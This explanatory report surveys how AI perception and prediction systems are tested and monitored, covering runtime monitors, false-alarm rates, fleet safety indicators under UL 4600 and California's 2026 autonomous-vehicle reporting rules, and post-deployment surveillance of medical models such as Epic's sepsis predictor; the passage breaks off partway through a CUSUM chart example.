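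Reviewers who catalogue failures also have to decide whether two incidents are of the same type, because giving one type several names would inflate any later estimate of unseen types. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for automating this work on records of sessions between users and AI agents. The required output for each session is a name and a one-sentence definition of the main failure, quotations as evidence, and a specific mechanism that would have detected or prevented the failure.

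With a simulator, a program can generate new situations as well as sort existing ones. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a tool that does this for an uncrewed aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it is pointing. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so trying every combination of ten settings for each of five conditions would take nearly seven months. The tool instead fits a statistical model to the completed runs and can concentrate the next ones near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

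The analysis compared two networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line, and the other made large errors when it was far out on the opposite side, but both steered the simulated aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their mistakes. In a separate check, engineers plotted where the images in a training set came from and found a different kind of gap, a missing scenario (level 3 in the table of specification levels). All the runs began in the usual way at one end of the runway, so the set had no images from an aircraft that joins the runway halfway along.

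### What runtime monitors measure

Once a system is in service, a monitor has to work without correct labels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the available designs, which differ mainly in the information they use.

Some monitors examine the input before the model processes it. Simple ones measure brightness or noise and can detect a faulty camera or drops of water on the lens. More elaborate ones use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary images, the autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the original and rebuilt images differ by more than a threshold. Because such a monitor is independent of the model, a separate team can develop it. However, two networks trained on the same images may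 learn different features, so the autoencoder may badly rebuild images that the model handles well and perfectly rebuild others that the model gets wrong.

Other monitors examine the model's activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. Engineers record which patterns of activation occur in training, and the monitor flags patterns that differ from them. Some versions save memory by storing only whether each unit was active. Others measure how far the values lie from the average for the predicted class. Activations reflect what the model has learned, but a large network produces a great many of them. The best layer to monitor also varies between datasets, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for choosing it.

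The simplest monitors use only the model's output, for instance by rejecting answers below a certain confidence. They miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, point out that a deep network's probabilities do not fully represent its uncertainty, and so cannot guarantee that a failure will be predicted. Better output monitors use additional evidence. They can run several models on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning. In video, a pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears in successive frames is probably a detection error. A laser scanner can detect an obstacle that the camera model missed, but it cannot help determine whether a speed sign reads 30 or 80.

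An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. Common responses are to hand control to a person, which is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, and to brake hard, which is dangerous on a motorway. The aircraft in He and Schumann's work can switch to a second network instead. Its monitor checks whether that network can meet the safety requirements in the current conditions, and switches to a simpler fallback system only if neither network can.

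The survey does not rank the designs, because published tests use different data and measures and their results conflict. In a 2021 joint benchmark by Ferreira and others, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### A monitor trained on degraded images

A monitor can estimate whether the model is likely to perform badly on an image, rather than whether the image is unusual. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) built one for a network that reads speed-limit signs, described in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. Their method starts with a list of conditions that could harm the network's performance, in this case haze and blur, which fog, spray or a greasy lens might cause.

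They took 4,110 small photographs of German speed signs, on which the network was 98 per cent accurate, and degraded them artificially. To add haze, they mixed a haze colour C into every pixel x:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At haze strength ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the haze colour remains. Blurring replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 versions of the whole set, or 102,750 images.

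They then measured the network's accuracy on each version and used it to assign that version a safety level. At 70 per cent or more, the car may drive normally. Between 40 and 70 per cent, it must limit its speed to give the camera more time, and below 40 per cent it must stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen versions fell in the top level, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. They also trained a second network to predict the level from a single image, using 82,200 of the images for training and the rest for testing. It was right 92 per cent of the time.

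A monitor that always answered "drive normally" would be right 60 per cent of the time, because 15 of the 25 versions belong to the top level. The random split also put different versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. Almost every sign in the test set had therefore appeared in training with more or less haze, so the test gives little evidence of how the monitor would perform on signs it has never encountered.

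The safety levels describe whole sets of images, not single answers. In a version where the network is 72 per cent accurate, it misreads 28 per cent of the signs, yet the correct label for every image in that version is "drive normally". The thresholds only illustrate the method, and a real car would need stricter ones. Even a perfect monitor of this type would only measure how bad the viewing conditions are, so it would let through a confident error on a clear day. Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a first demonstration and say that real conditions probably need more factors and more complicated transformations.

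### Strange inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, or flagging inputs unlike the training data. Guérin and others object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one, and the survey by Ferreira and colleagues repeats the argument. They propose judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's actual errors.

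Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting errors. Suppose a car records 900 familiar frames and 100 strange ones, and the model is wrong on 18 of the familiar frames and 30 of the strange ones. Even a perfect novelty detector, which flags all 100 strange frames and nothing else, would flag 70 frames that the model got right and miss 18 of the 48 errors. The 2021 benchmark showed the same pattern in practice. Most methods based on out-of-distribution detection produced many false alarms and many misses when the researchers scored them on whether the model had failed.

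Novelty does imply error in one case, when the model has no category for the object in the image. If it can only choose between categories such as "road", "car" and "person", it will mislabel a dog crossing the street. A wrong label isn't always dangerous, though. A car that mistakes the dog for a person will probably brake, as it should, and one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive no differently. Whether an error matters depends on the car's speed and position as well as on the image, so Guérin and others have also proposed testing a monitor inside the complete system. They would measure the hazards it removes, those that remain and how much it interrupts normal operation. Such experiments have mainly been done in simulation. In one, a combination of four monitors prevented every case in the test set in which a neural network would have steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

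Novelty detection also has a mathematical limit. Let D be the probability that a detector raises an alarm on a novel input and F the probability that it does so on a familiar one. Then

D − F ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between the two populations of inputs, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. The proof takes one step. The inputs that trigger an alarm are themselves such a set, so the two probabilities of an alarm can't differ by more than d. If novel and familiar images overlap so much that d is 0.6, a detector with 5 per cent false alarms catches at most 65 per cent of the novel images, however much data its designers have.

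In practice the designers don't know d, because they have no sample of the novelties to come. Any detector that leaves some inputs unflagged will fail completely if the next novelty consists of such inputs. Designers can therefore guarantee a detection rate for such a detector only by assuming something about what the novelties will look like, for example that they will differ from familiar objects in shape or texture. This assumption may be reasonable for animals on a road, but it is much less reasonable for familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign.

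### False alarms when novelty is rare

A detector that tests well can still be useless on the road if the inputs it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains something novel, and the detector catches 95 per cent of novel frames while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so only about 0.2 per cent of its alarms would be real. A car processing ten frames a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average.

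For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, with no loss of detection. Yet according to the survey, one of the standard measures is the detection rate at the threshold where a monitor accepts 95 per cent of valid inputs, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. A detector can therefore get an excellent score at a setting that no car could use. Another common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen valid one. This probability doesn't depend on how rare invalid inputs are, so it can't reveal the problem either.

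*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a model that inspects welds on the rear axles of Renault cars. The monitor flags images that are too dark, too bright or blurred. LNE, a French testing institute, independently evaluated it on 11,000 randomly selected images. The monitor detected between 90 and 100 per cent of the disturbed images, depending on the type of disturbance, but between 21 and 32 per cent of its alarms were false, which Kaakai and Raffi considered still too many.

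Those percentages depend on how many disturbed images the test set contained. For horizontal motion blur, the monitor caught 96 per cent of disturbed images, and 68 per cent of its alarms were correct. If half the test images were blurred, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent on good images. At that rate, in a plant where one image in a hundred was blurred, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. A factory may tolerate false alarms if they only require someone to check a weld again, but a driverless car that brakes for a false alarm can cause a collision.

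A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several warnings in a row. Kaakai and Raffi argue that in a well-designed system a single wrong output should not cause an accident, so persistent failures matter more. They propose combining checks of the present moment, the recent past and the trend, although they had tested only the first. In the road example, if each frame were independent of the last, requiring three consecutive warnings would cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent and the detection rate to 86 per cent. If one sequence in 10,000 is novel, about 41 per cent of alarms would then be real. The actual gain is smaller because successive video frames are nearly identical, and a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one will probably do so in the next two. Engineers therefore have to measure the gain on recorded driving. A car approaching a pedestrian at speed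 may also not have time to wait for repeated warnings.

### Who chose the unknowns

In nearly all these tests, the experimenter decided in advance what would count as unknown. According to the survey, researchers usually test novelty detection by training a model on one collection of images and using another collection, with different categories, as the novelties, or by hiding some categories of a single collection during training. To test for changed conditions, they add artificial noise to images or alter the weather in a driving simulator. The resulting detection rate is valid for those images, but it does not estimate the chance of catching a failure that nobody has thought of.

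Vardal and colleagues' method depends on people anticipating harmful conditions, since its first step is to list them. A strip of tape that turns a 3 into an 8 leaves the sign sharp and free of haze, so the monitor's training gives no reason to expect an alarm. Adding tape to the list would address that case but not other conditions that nobody has listed.

*Beat the Machine* comes closest to testing whether people can find unforeseen errors. Nobody planted the errors, and the workers found them in a model that had done well in ordinary tests. But the researchers decided which kind of mistake to pay for, and the workers could submit only pages they recognised as hateful. The method can therefore uncover what the developers overlooked and other people know, but not conditions unknown to everyone.

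A fairer test of a monitor would fix its design first and then run it on recordings made later, in places its developers didn't choose. Reviewers would label a random sample of the frames it did not flag, as well as those it did. Such a test can include surprises that nobody selected, but it needs many labels. If reviewers check 3,000 unflagged frames and find no dangerous error, the rule of three gives a rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At ten frames a second, that still allows one dangerous error every 100 seconds. To show that the rate is below one frame in a million, they would have to label three million and again find none.

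## Monitoring vehicle fleets in service

A runtime monitor checks one moment in one car, often within a fraction of a second. A company that runs hundreds of cars can also count events across the fleet and review recordings to establish what happened. This slower monitoring can reveal a hazard that no scenario covers, because people can count bad outcomes without predicting their causes. If cars keep driving into closed lanes, the count rises whether the cause is a missing cone, a handwritten sign or something nobody has thought of.

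A company can also check the assumptions in its safety case before any car does something wrong. Suppose engineers accepted a hazard because they expected each car to meet it only once in 100 years. A fleet of 3,650 cars would then meet it about 36 times a year. If the logs contain one such event every day, the engineers underestimated its frequency tenfold, even if every event ended harmlessly.

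### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires companies to build such checks into the safety case as safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman's blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), based largely on ideas from Aaron Kane, strictly defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A breach of the threshold shows that the claim is false. The share of objects that one camera misses is not an SPI by itself, because the acceptable number of misses depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. The smoothness of the ride in corners is not an SPI either, unless a safety claim depends on it.

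Koopman wants safety performance indicators because the people who write a safety case may forget something or assume something untrue. A breach of an indicator shows that the safety case has a flaw, though not necessarily what caused it. Many breaches require no action by an individual car, and some are visible only in data from the whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, the first incident may be the permitted one or the start of a series.

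Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) went through the requirements of UL 4600 clause by clause in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The standard requires companies to collect data on breaches of safety performance indicators (SPIs) and use it to improve the vehicle. When they update the software, they must also consider whether the SPIs need to change. Companies cannot rely only on lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened, such as collisions. They also need leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which should give a warning before a serious loss.

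An indicator for a broad claim, such as the total rate of collisions, covers every cause, including those the safety case does not list, but it may not change until people have been harmed. *DRSPI* (2022) argues that indicators for detailed claims deep in the argument can show that a safety case is failing before any safety event occurs. However, Ratiu and colleagues point out that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and that a claim can be false while its indicators stay within their thresholds. They therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs and no indicator lower in the argument has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators was insufficient. The reason may be an unknown unknown, or thresholds that were set too loosely.

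After a breach, engineers look for the cause and decide how much the risk has risen. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links safety measurements to the risk model behind a safety case, so that engineers can revise the estimated risk as data come in. Its example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously. For road fleets, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds and closing off areas to grounding every car. Engineers have less time to choose a response when the fleet is larger. If cars meet a hazard once per million miles, a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day meets it about every 100 days, and one that drives a million miles a day meets it daily.

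### What a threshold can detect

Suppose a safety case claims that cars enter a closed lane at most once per million miles, and the company checks the claim after 3 million miles. By the rule of three, a record without a single entry would just support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. But a fleet exactly at the permitted rate expects three entries, so the company has to decide how many are too many. If entries occur independently and the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k entries is

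P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The company might raise an alarm at eight entries or more. With λ = 3, the probability of eight or more is 1.2 per cent, so a fleet at the permitted rate would rarely cause a false alarm. If the true rate has doubled, λ is 6 and the probability of an alarm is only 26 per cent. If the rate has tripled, the company would still miss the increase about a third of the time.

If the company lowered the threshold to six entries, it would detect a doubled rate 55 per cent of the time, but false alarms would rise to 8 per cent. It can do better by waiting until the cars have driven more miles or by counting a more frequent event. The last row of the table assumes that cars brake late or swerve in front of a closed lane ten times as often as they enter one.

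| What the company counts | Expected at the permitted rate | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubled rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane entries in 3 million miles | 3 | 8 | 1.2% | 26% |
| Lane entries in 12 million miles | 12 | 21 | 1.2% | 76% |
| Late braking or swerving in 3 million miles | 30 | 44 | 1.0% | 99% |

Under the strict definition of an SPI, a breach falsifies the claim, but when chance affects the count, a breach only makes the claim hard to believe, and the absence of a breach only weakly supports it. A company with 100 such indicators would have about one false alarm in every checking period. The calculation also assumes independent events, so eight entries into the same closed lane on one morning provide little more evidence than one.

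### Earlier signals and their blind spots

Late braking is a precursor, an event that tends to come before harm and happens more often than harm does. The 99 per cent in the table depends on precursors and lane entries rising together, and they may not. A car will brake hard if it recognises a closure late, but will drive in without braking if it doesn't recognise the closure at all. Precursor counts are therefore least useful for detecting confident errors, because lane entries can increase while the number of precursors stays flat.

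Counts of robotaxis' requests for remote help have the same weakness. Koopman calls it a huge technical challenge for a robotaxi to detect when it needs help, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The number of requests could fall because the cars have improved or because they have stopped detecting their difficulties.

Companies also have to check that a precursor predicts harm. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the risk that leading indicators predicted with the losses that followed, and recalibrating the indicators. Hard braking is a plausible precursor. In human driving, abrupt manoeuvres are associated with a higher risk of crashing, and 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a lower rate of hard braking isn't always better, because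 a vehicle should brake hard when a child runs into the road.

Comparing harm before and after an update takes a long time because serious harm is rare. Suppose an update halves the rate of needless hard braking, and over the next period the fleet has five rear-end collisions, when ten would be expected at the old rate. Even if the true collision rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer collisions about 7 per cent of the time. The company would need several such periods to be confident that reducing needless braking had also reduced collisions.

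### Events that fit no existing category

Indicators cover only what someone decided to measure, so to find other hazards, people have to examine events they cannot explain. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), another of Koopman's posts, describes a metric based on this work. For each odd event, reviewers ask whether the engineers already knew what the car should have done. If they did, and the software got it wrong, the event is an ordinary defect. It counts as a surprise only if it reveals a missing requirement or a condition the engineers did not know belonged in the ODD.

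The rate of surprises during testing gives a rough forecast of how often new ones will appear soon after release. This forecast is similar to Good and Turing's estimate of unseen types and has the same limits. If surprises become more frequent, an update may have made the cars worse, or something may have changed on the roads.

The rate of surprises also depends on how hard people look for them. A company that halves its reviewing staff will find fewer surprises even if its cars haven't improved. It can partly correct for this by reporting surprises per thousand recordings reviewed, and by including a random sample of driving in which nothing seemed to happen. Koopman wants companies to treat an odd event as a safety problem even if it did no damage, and to fix the cause the first time they see it.

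Software can help select recordings, but it may miss the ones that show unforeseen failures. According to *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, an unforeseen scenario can arise from a change in how the system behaves over time while its data still look normal. For instance, a car's steering commands and movements could both stay within their usual ranges while the relation between them changed. Existing anomaly detection methods for such data look for shifted values, so they are poorly suited to this kind of failure.

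### What American companies must report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of autonomous vehicles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June 2026 hearing, gives a total of 927 reported crashes in the preceding 12 months. Since 2021, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, including seven with serious injuries, and two deaths. These counts are lagging indicators, and calculating a crash rate from them would require the miles driven.

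California's earlier rules required reports on more than crashes, but mainly during testing. Test fleets had to report their disengagements each year, including every time a test driver took over for safety. Companies with a permit for commercial service, or "deployment", had no duty to report crashes or disengagements to the DMV, though it received crash reports anyway. The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 abolished disengagement reports and introduced other reporting requirements.

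| Subject of report | Test fleets | Deployed fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | In the federal format | In the federal format |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver took over because of one | Quarterly, for cars in which a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | In driverless testing | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |

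An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report includes how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were immobilised at the same time. Simultaneous immobilisations suggest a common cause, which separate reports could hide.

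On roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, test fleets must report braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV chose these thresholds to exclude harmless manoeuvres and to focus on roads where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. It will therefore not receive reports of hard braking on slower residential streets.

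The California DMV no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It accepted the industry's argument that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, when nothing has failed. A company with cautious test drivers could therefore look worse than one whose drivers wait until the last moment. The DMV expects reports of system failures and immobilisations to reflect real risks more accurately.

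Disengagements were a source of surprises, although the objection to raw counts of them is sound. *Surprise Metrics* recommends sorting them by cause and counting only those that reveal a gap in the requirements. Under the new rules, a takeover during testing is reportable only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. If a car with nothing broken steers towards a hazard and the driver intervenes, it is unclear whether the company must report it, largely because the DMV and the companies could interpret "malfunction" in different ways. A narrow reading would exclude the failures that ISO 21448 addresses, in which every part works as built.

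The largest fleet also does not have to file regular braking reports. The California DMV's adopted rules for commercial fleets, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require braking data only when a company applies for a permit, covering the previous 12 months, although the agency's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists hard braking among the new measures. Waymo, the only company running a commercial driverless service in the state, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and September 2025. All companies together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

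### In-service reporting in Europe

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on the type approval of fully automated vehicles, includes in-service reporting by manufacturers. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that also provides for in-service monitoring.

Even when events must be reported, someone has to decide how many are too many. *In use monitoring of AVs*, a report from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes a scheme in which the operator collects the data and the manufacturer calculates the safety performance indicators (SPIs). An in-use regulator develops the safety targets and thresholds, for which the approval authority is accountable. The regulator also compares the results with conventional driving and can then place new requirements on the companies. This arrangement prevents a manufacturer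 from choosing a threshold that its own fleet will never breach, but the regulator still relies on numbers that the companies supply.

### What companies know and regulators don't

According to the California State Assembly paper, immobilisations had become common, yet the DMV knew of them only from social media and news reports. The new duty should reduce this gap, but not every long stop meets the definition of an immobilisation. A stop doesn't count if the car eventually drives on by itself, perhaps after advice from remote staff, because nobody has retrieved or driven it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and the paper reports that they ultimately completed their trips.

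Some reports also record only how the software classified an object. For each braking event, a company must give the type of object that the driving system identified as the reason. If a car brakes because its software has misclassified a road sign as a vehicle, as in ISO's example, the company can report a vehicle and still meet the requirement. The California DMV had proposed requiring companies to explain what caused each braking event when they sought to change a driverless testing permit, but it dropped the idea because every case would have needed manual review. It can still request details of any incident on a public road that it knows about.

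Police officers are another source of information, but their notices also reach the DMV through the manufacturer. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV has no routine way to discover that a manufacturer has failed to forward a notice.

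Public complaints are not a reliable record of failures in service. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority told the state's utilities regulator that emergency calls about stopped cars probably covered only a fraction of the stops. Most calls came late at night, when few people are around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call an emergency number.

A regulator can estimate how many cases it is missing by comparing incomplete lists from different sources. Suppose a company reports 60 immobilisations and emergency services have records of 20, of which 12 are also in the company's list. The company has reported 60 per cent of the cases that the emergency services know about. If it has reported the same share of all cases, the true total is about 100. This method assumes that a case's presence in one list doesn't affect its chance of being in the other.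 But a long stop on a busy street is more likely to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher. For commercial fleets, California's immobilisation reports include the time and location of each event, which makes it possible to match cases across lists.

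## Monitoring medical AI in clinical use

Mistakes by medical software are often harder to notice and count than car collisions, which leave visible damage and which the company usually learns of at once. Suppose a program warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its detection rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent. In a hospital with five sepsis cases a day, the program would miss one more patient every two days. Spread across ten wards, that is an average of one extra miss per ward about every three weeks. These patients were already ill, so staff on any one ward would have little reason to suspect the software.

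The true outcome may also arrive late. Nobody can score a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well the same model predicts survival after five days, which gives an earlier warning if its accuracy at five days and at 30 days tend to fall together. The hospital never learns of some outcomes, for instance when a patient goes home and falls ill elsewhere.

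Clinicians also act on the software's predictions. If a doctor responds to a sepsis warning and treats the patient in time, the patient stays well and the record shows a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that such actions change the labels that evaluators use to judge the model. The opposite distortion is more dangerous. If a model wrongly predicts that some patients will die whatever anyone does, and doctors then withhold treatment, the patients die and the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful model can still rank patients accurately after deployment, while a useful one can appear to get worse.

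### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

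The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one in every 38 patients flagged.

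*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* raises the possibility that successful treatment could account for some of the apparent false alarms in the Michigan result. Successful treatment is a poor explanation for the 1,709 patients who developed sepsis without an alert.

Only a deliberate comparison of stored scores with patient records revealed the problem, and the results appeared about three years after the model's release. The dispute that followed was partly about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already,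 so a model can score well by reflecting the doctor's judgement without giving any useful warning. More training data of the same kind would not have corrected either fault, because both came from choices about what the model should predict and which information it should use.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. Even with thresholds set this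 way, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

These figures may somewhat overstate the system's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version, which makes a large distortion less likely. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

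### The Michigan alerts in April 2020

Before that first evaluation was published, the same model caused a different problem at the same university. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to spurious alerts caused by dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, but now many patients had a fever because of a new virus.

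Nurses revealed the problem by complaining about the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the increase in alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's.

| | Week starting 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | Week starting 21 days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
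| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. If all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only others had left, the share would have been 14 per cent. The extra alerts therefore came from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right, so their counts support the nurses' complaint but do not show how far the model's accuracy had fallen.

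A simple chart of alerts might have shown the change sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9 or 10 per cent for two months, then reached 15 per cent in the week starting 14 days after the first case. That was about a week before Michigan stopped the alerts. Michigan later turned them back on. Wong and colleagues report that all four of their study sites were using the original model's alerts before they installed the new version, which Michigan did in late 2024.

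Finlayson and colleagues list less dramatic causes of dataset shift, such as new laboratory tests, changed diagnostic codes and a merger with a hospital that serves different patients. They recommend that each hospital have a committee to oversee its AI systems, and that new software first run silently, with its output hidden from clinicians. Hospitals can also monitor the inputs, which requires no outcome data. However, as with novelty detectors in cars, a change in the inputs does not necessarily mean that the system is making errors. Finlayson and colleagues also cite high-sensitivity troponin tests, which detect heart damage, as an example of a change that alters what a result means. Yet when two hospitals adopted such a test in 2015, the monitoring system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* detected no shift in the data.

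### Correcting for treatment

In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe how to choose a monitoring method when treatment distorts the recorded data. The group, from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends four steps: choosing candidate properties to monitor, listing the biases in each data source, writing down possible methods, and comparing them. A company has the most freedom to do this before its software goes into use.

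One example is a hypothetical program that estimates a surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting, with and without an anti-nausea drug. A hospital could monitor it with observational data, meaning ordinary records of what doctors chose to do. These records are plentiful but have several biases.

| Bias | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Selection | Doctors consult the program only for some patients, such as difficult cases |
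| Timing | Doctors consult it earlier or later than its makers intended |
| Altered outcomes | Doctors choose the treatment partly on the program's advice |
| Uneven measurement | Software that finds cases of nausea in the records makes more errors for some patients than for others |
| Circular outcomes | Staff are more likely to record nausea in a patient whom the program rated as high-risk |

Altered outcomes alone can hide a serious decline in the program's accuracy. Suppose the program predicts that 100 patients will be fine without the drug, but 20 of them would be sick. Its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "no nausea" predictions that are right, is 80 per cent. Doctors give the drug to 30 of the patients who look unwell, including 15 of those 20. Only five of the 70 untreated patients are sick, so the NPV calculated from their records is 93 per cent.

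The alternative is interventional data, for which the hospital assigns the drug at random, with known probabilities. If patients of a certain kind have a one-in-four chance of going without it, each untreated patient can stand in for four patients of that kind. Feng and colleagues think hospitals might accept this for nausea, which is not life-threatening. A hospital would be very unlikely to withhold antibiotics at random from patients with suspected sepsis.

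With observational data, analysts have to estimate the treatment probabilities, so they need to collect data before monitoring can begin. They must assume that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment, and that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. They can't verify these assumptions. The first assumption also becomes less plausible as the program improves, because doctors who trust it will treat nearly all similar patients alike.

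The framework compares three properties that a hospital could monitor. One is the average predictive value, which is easy to understand. Another is the predictive value in each of several chosen subgroups. The strictest requires that the predicted risk never be too extreme for any kind of patient:

s(f − p) ≤ δ

Here f is the predicted risk, p is the true risk and δ is the permitted error. The sign s is +1 if f is above one half and −1 if it is below. If the program predicts a 5 per cent risk for patients whose true risk is 20 per cent, the left side is 0.15, well above a permitted error of 0.02. The test compares the prediction for the treatment each patient actually received with that patient's outcome, so it doesn't need one patient to stand in for others.

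### A CUSUM chart step by step

For each property, Feng and colleagues use a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954. Suppose a hospital requires an NPV of at least 90 per cent, and the program has so far achieved 95 per cent. Leaving treatment aside for a moment, the chart starts at zero. After each "no nausea" prediction, staff find out what happened and calculate

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.9 − yₜ)

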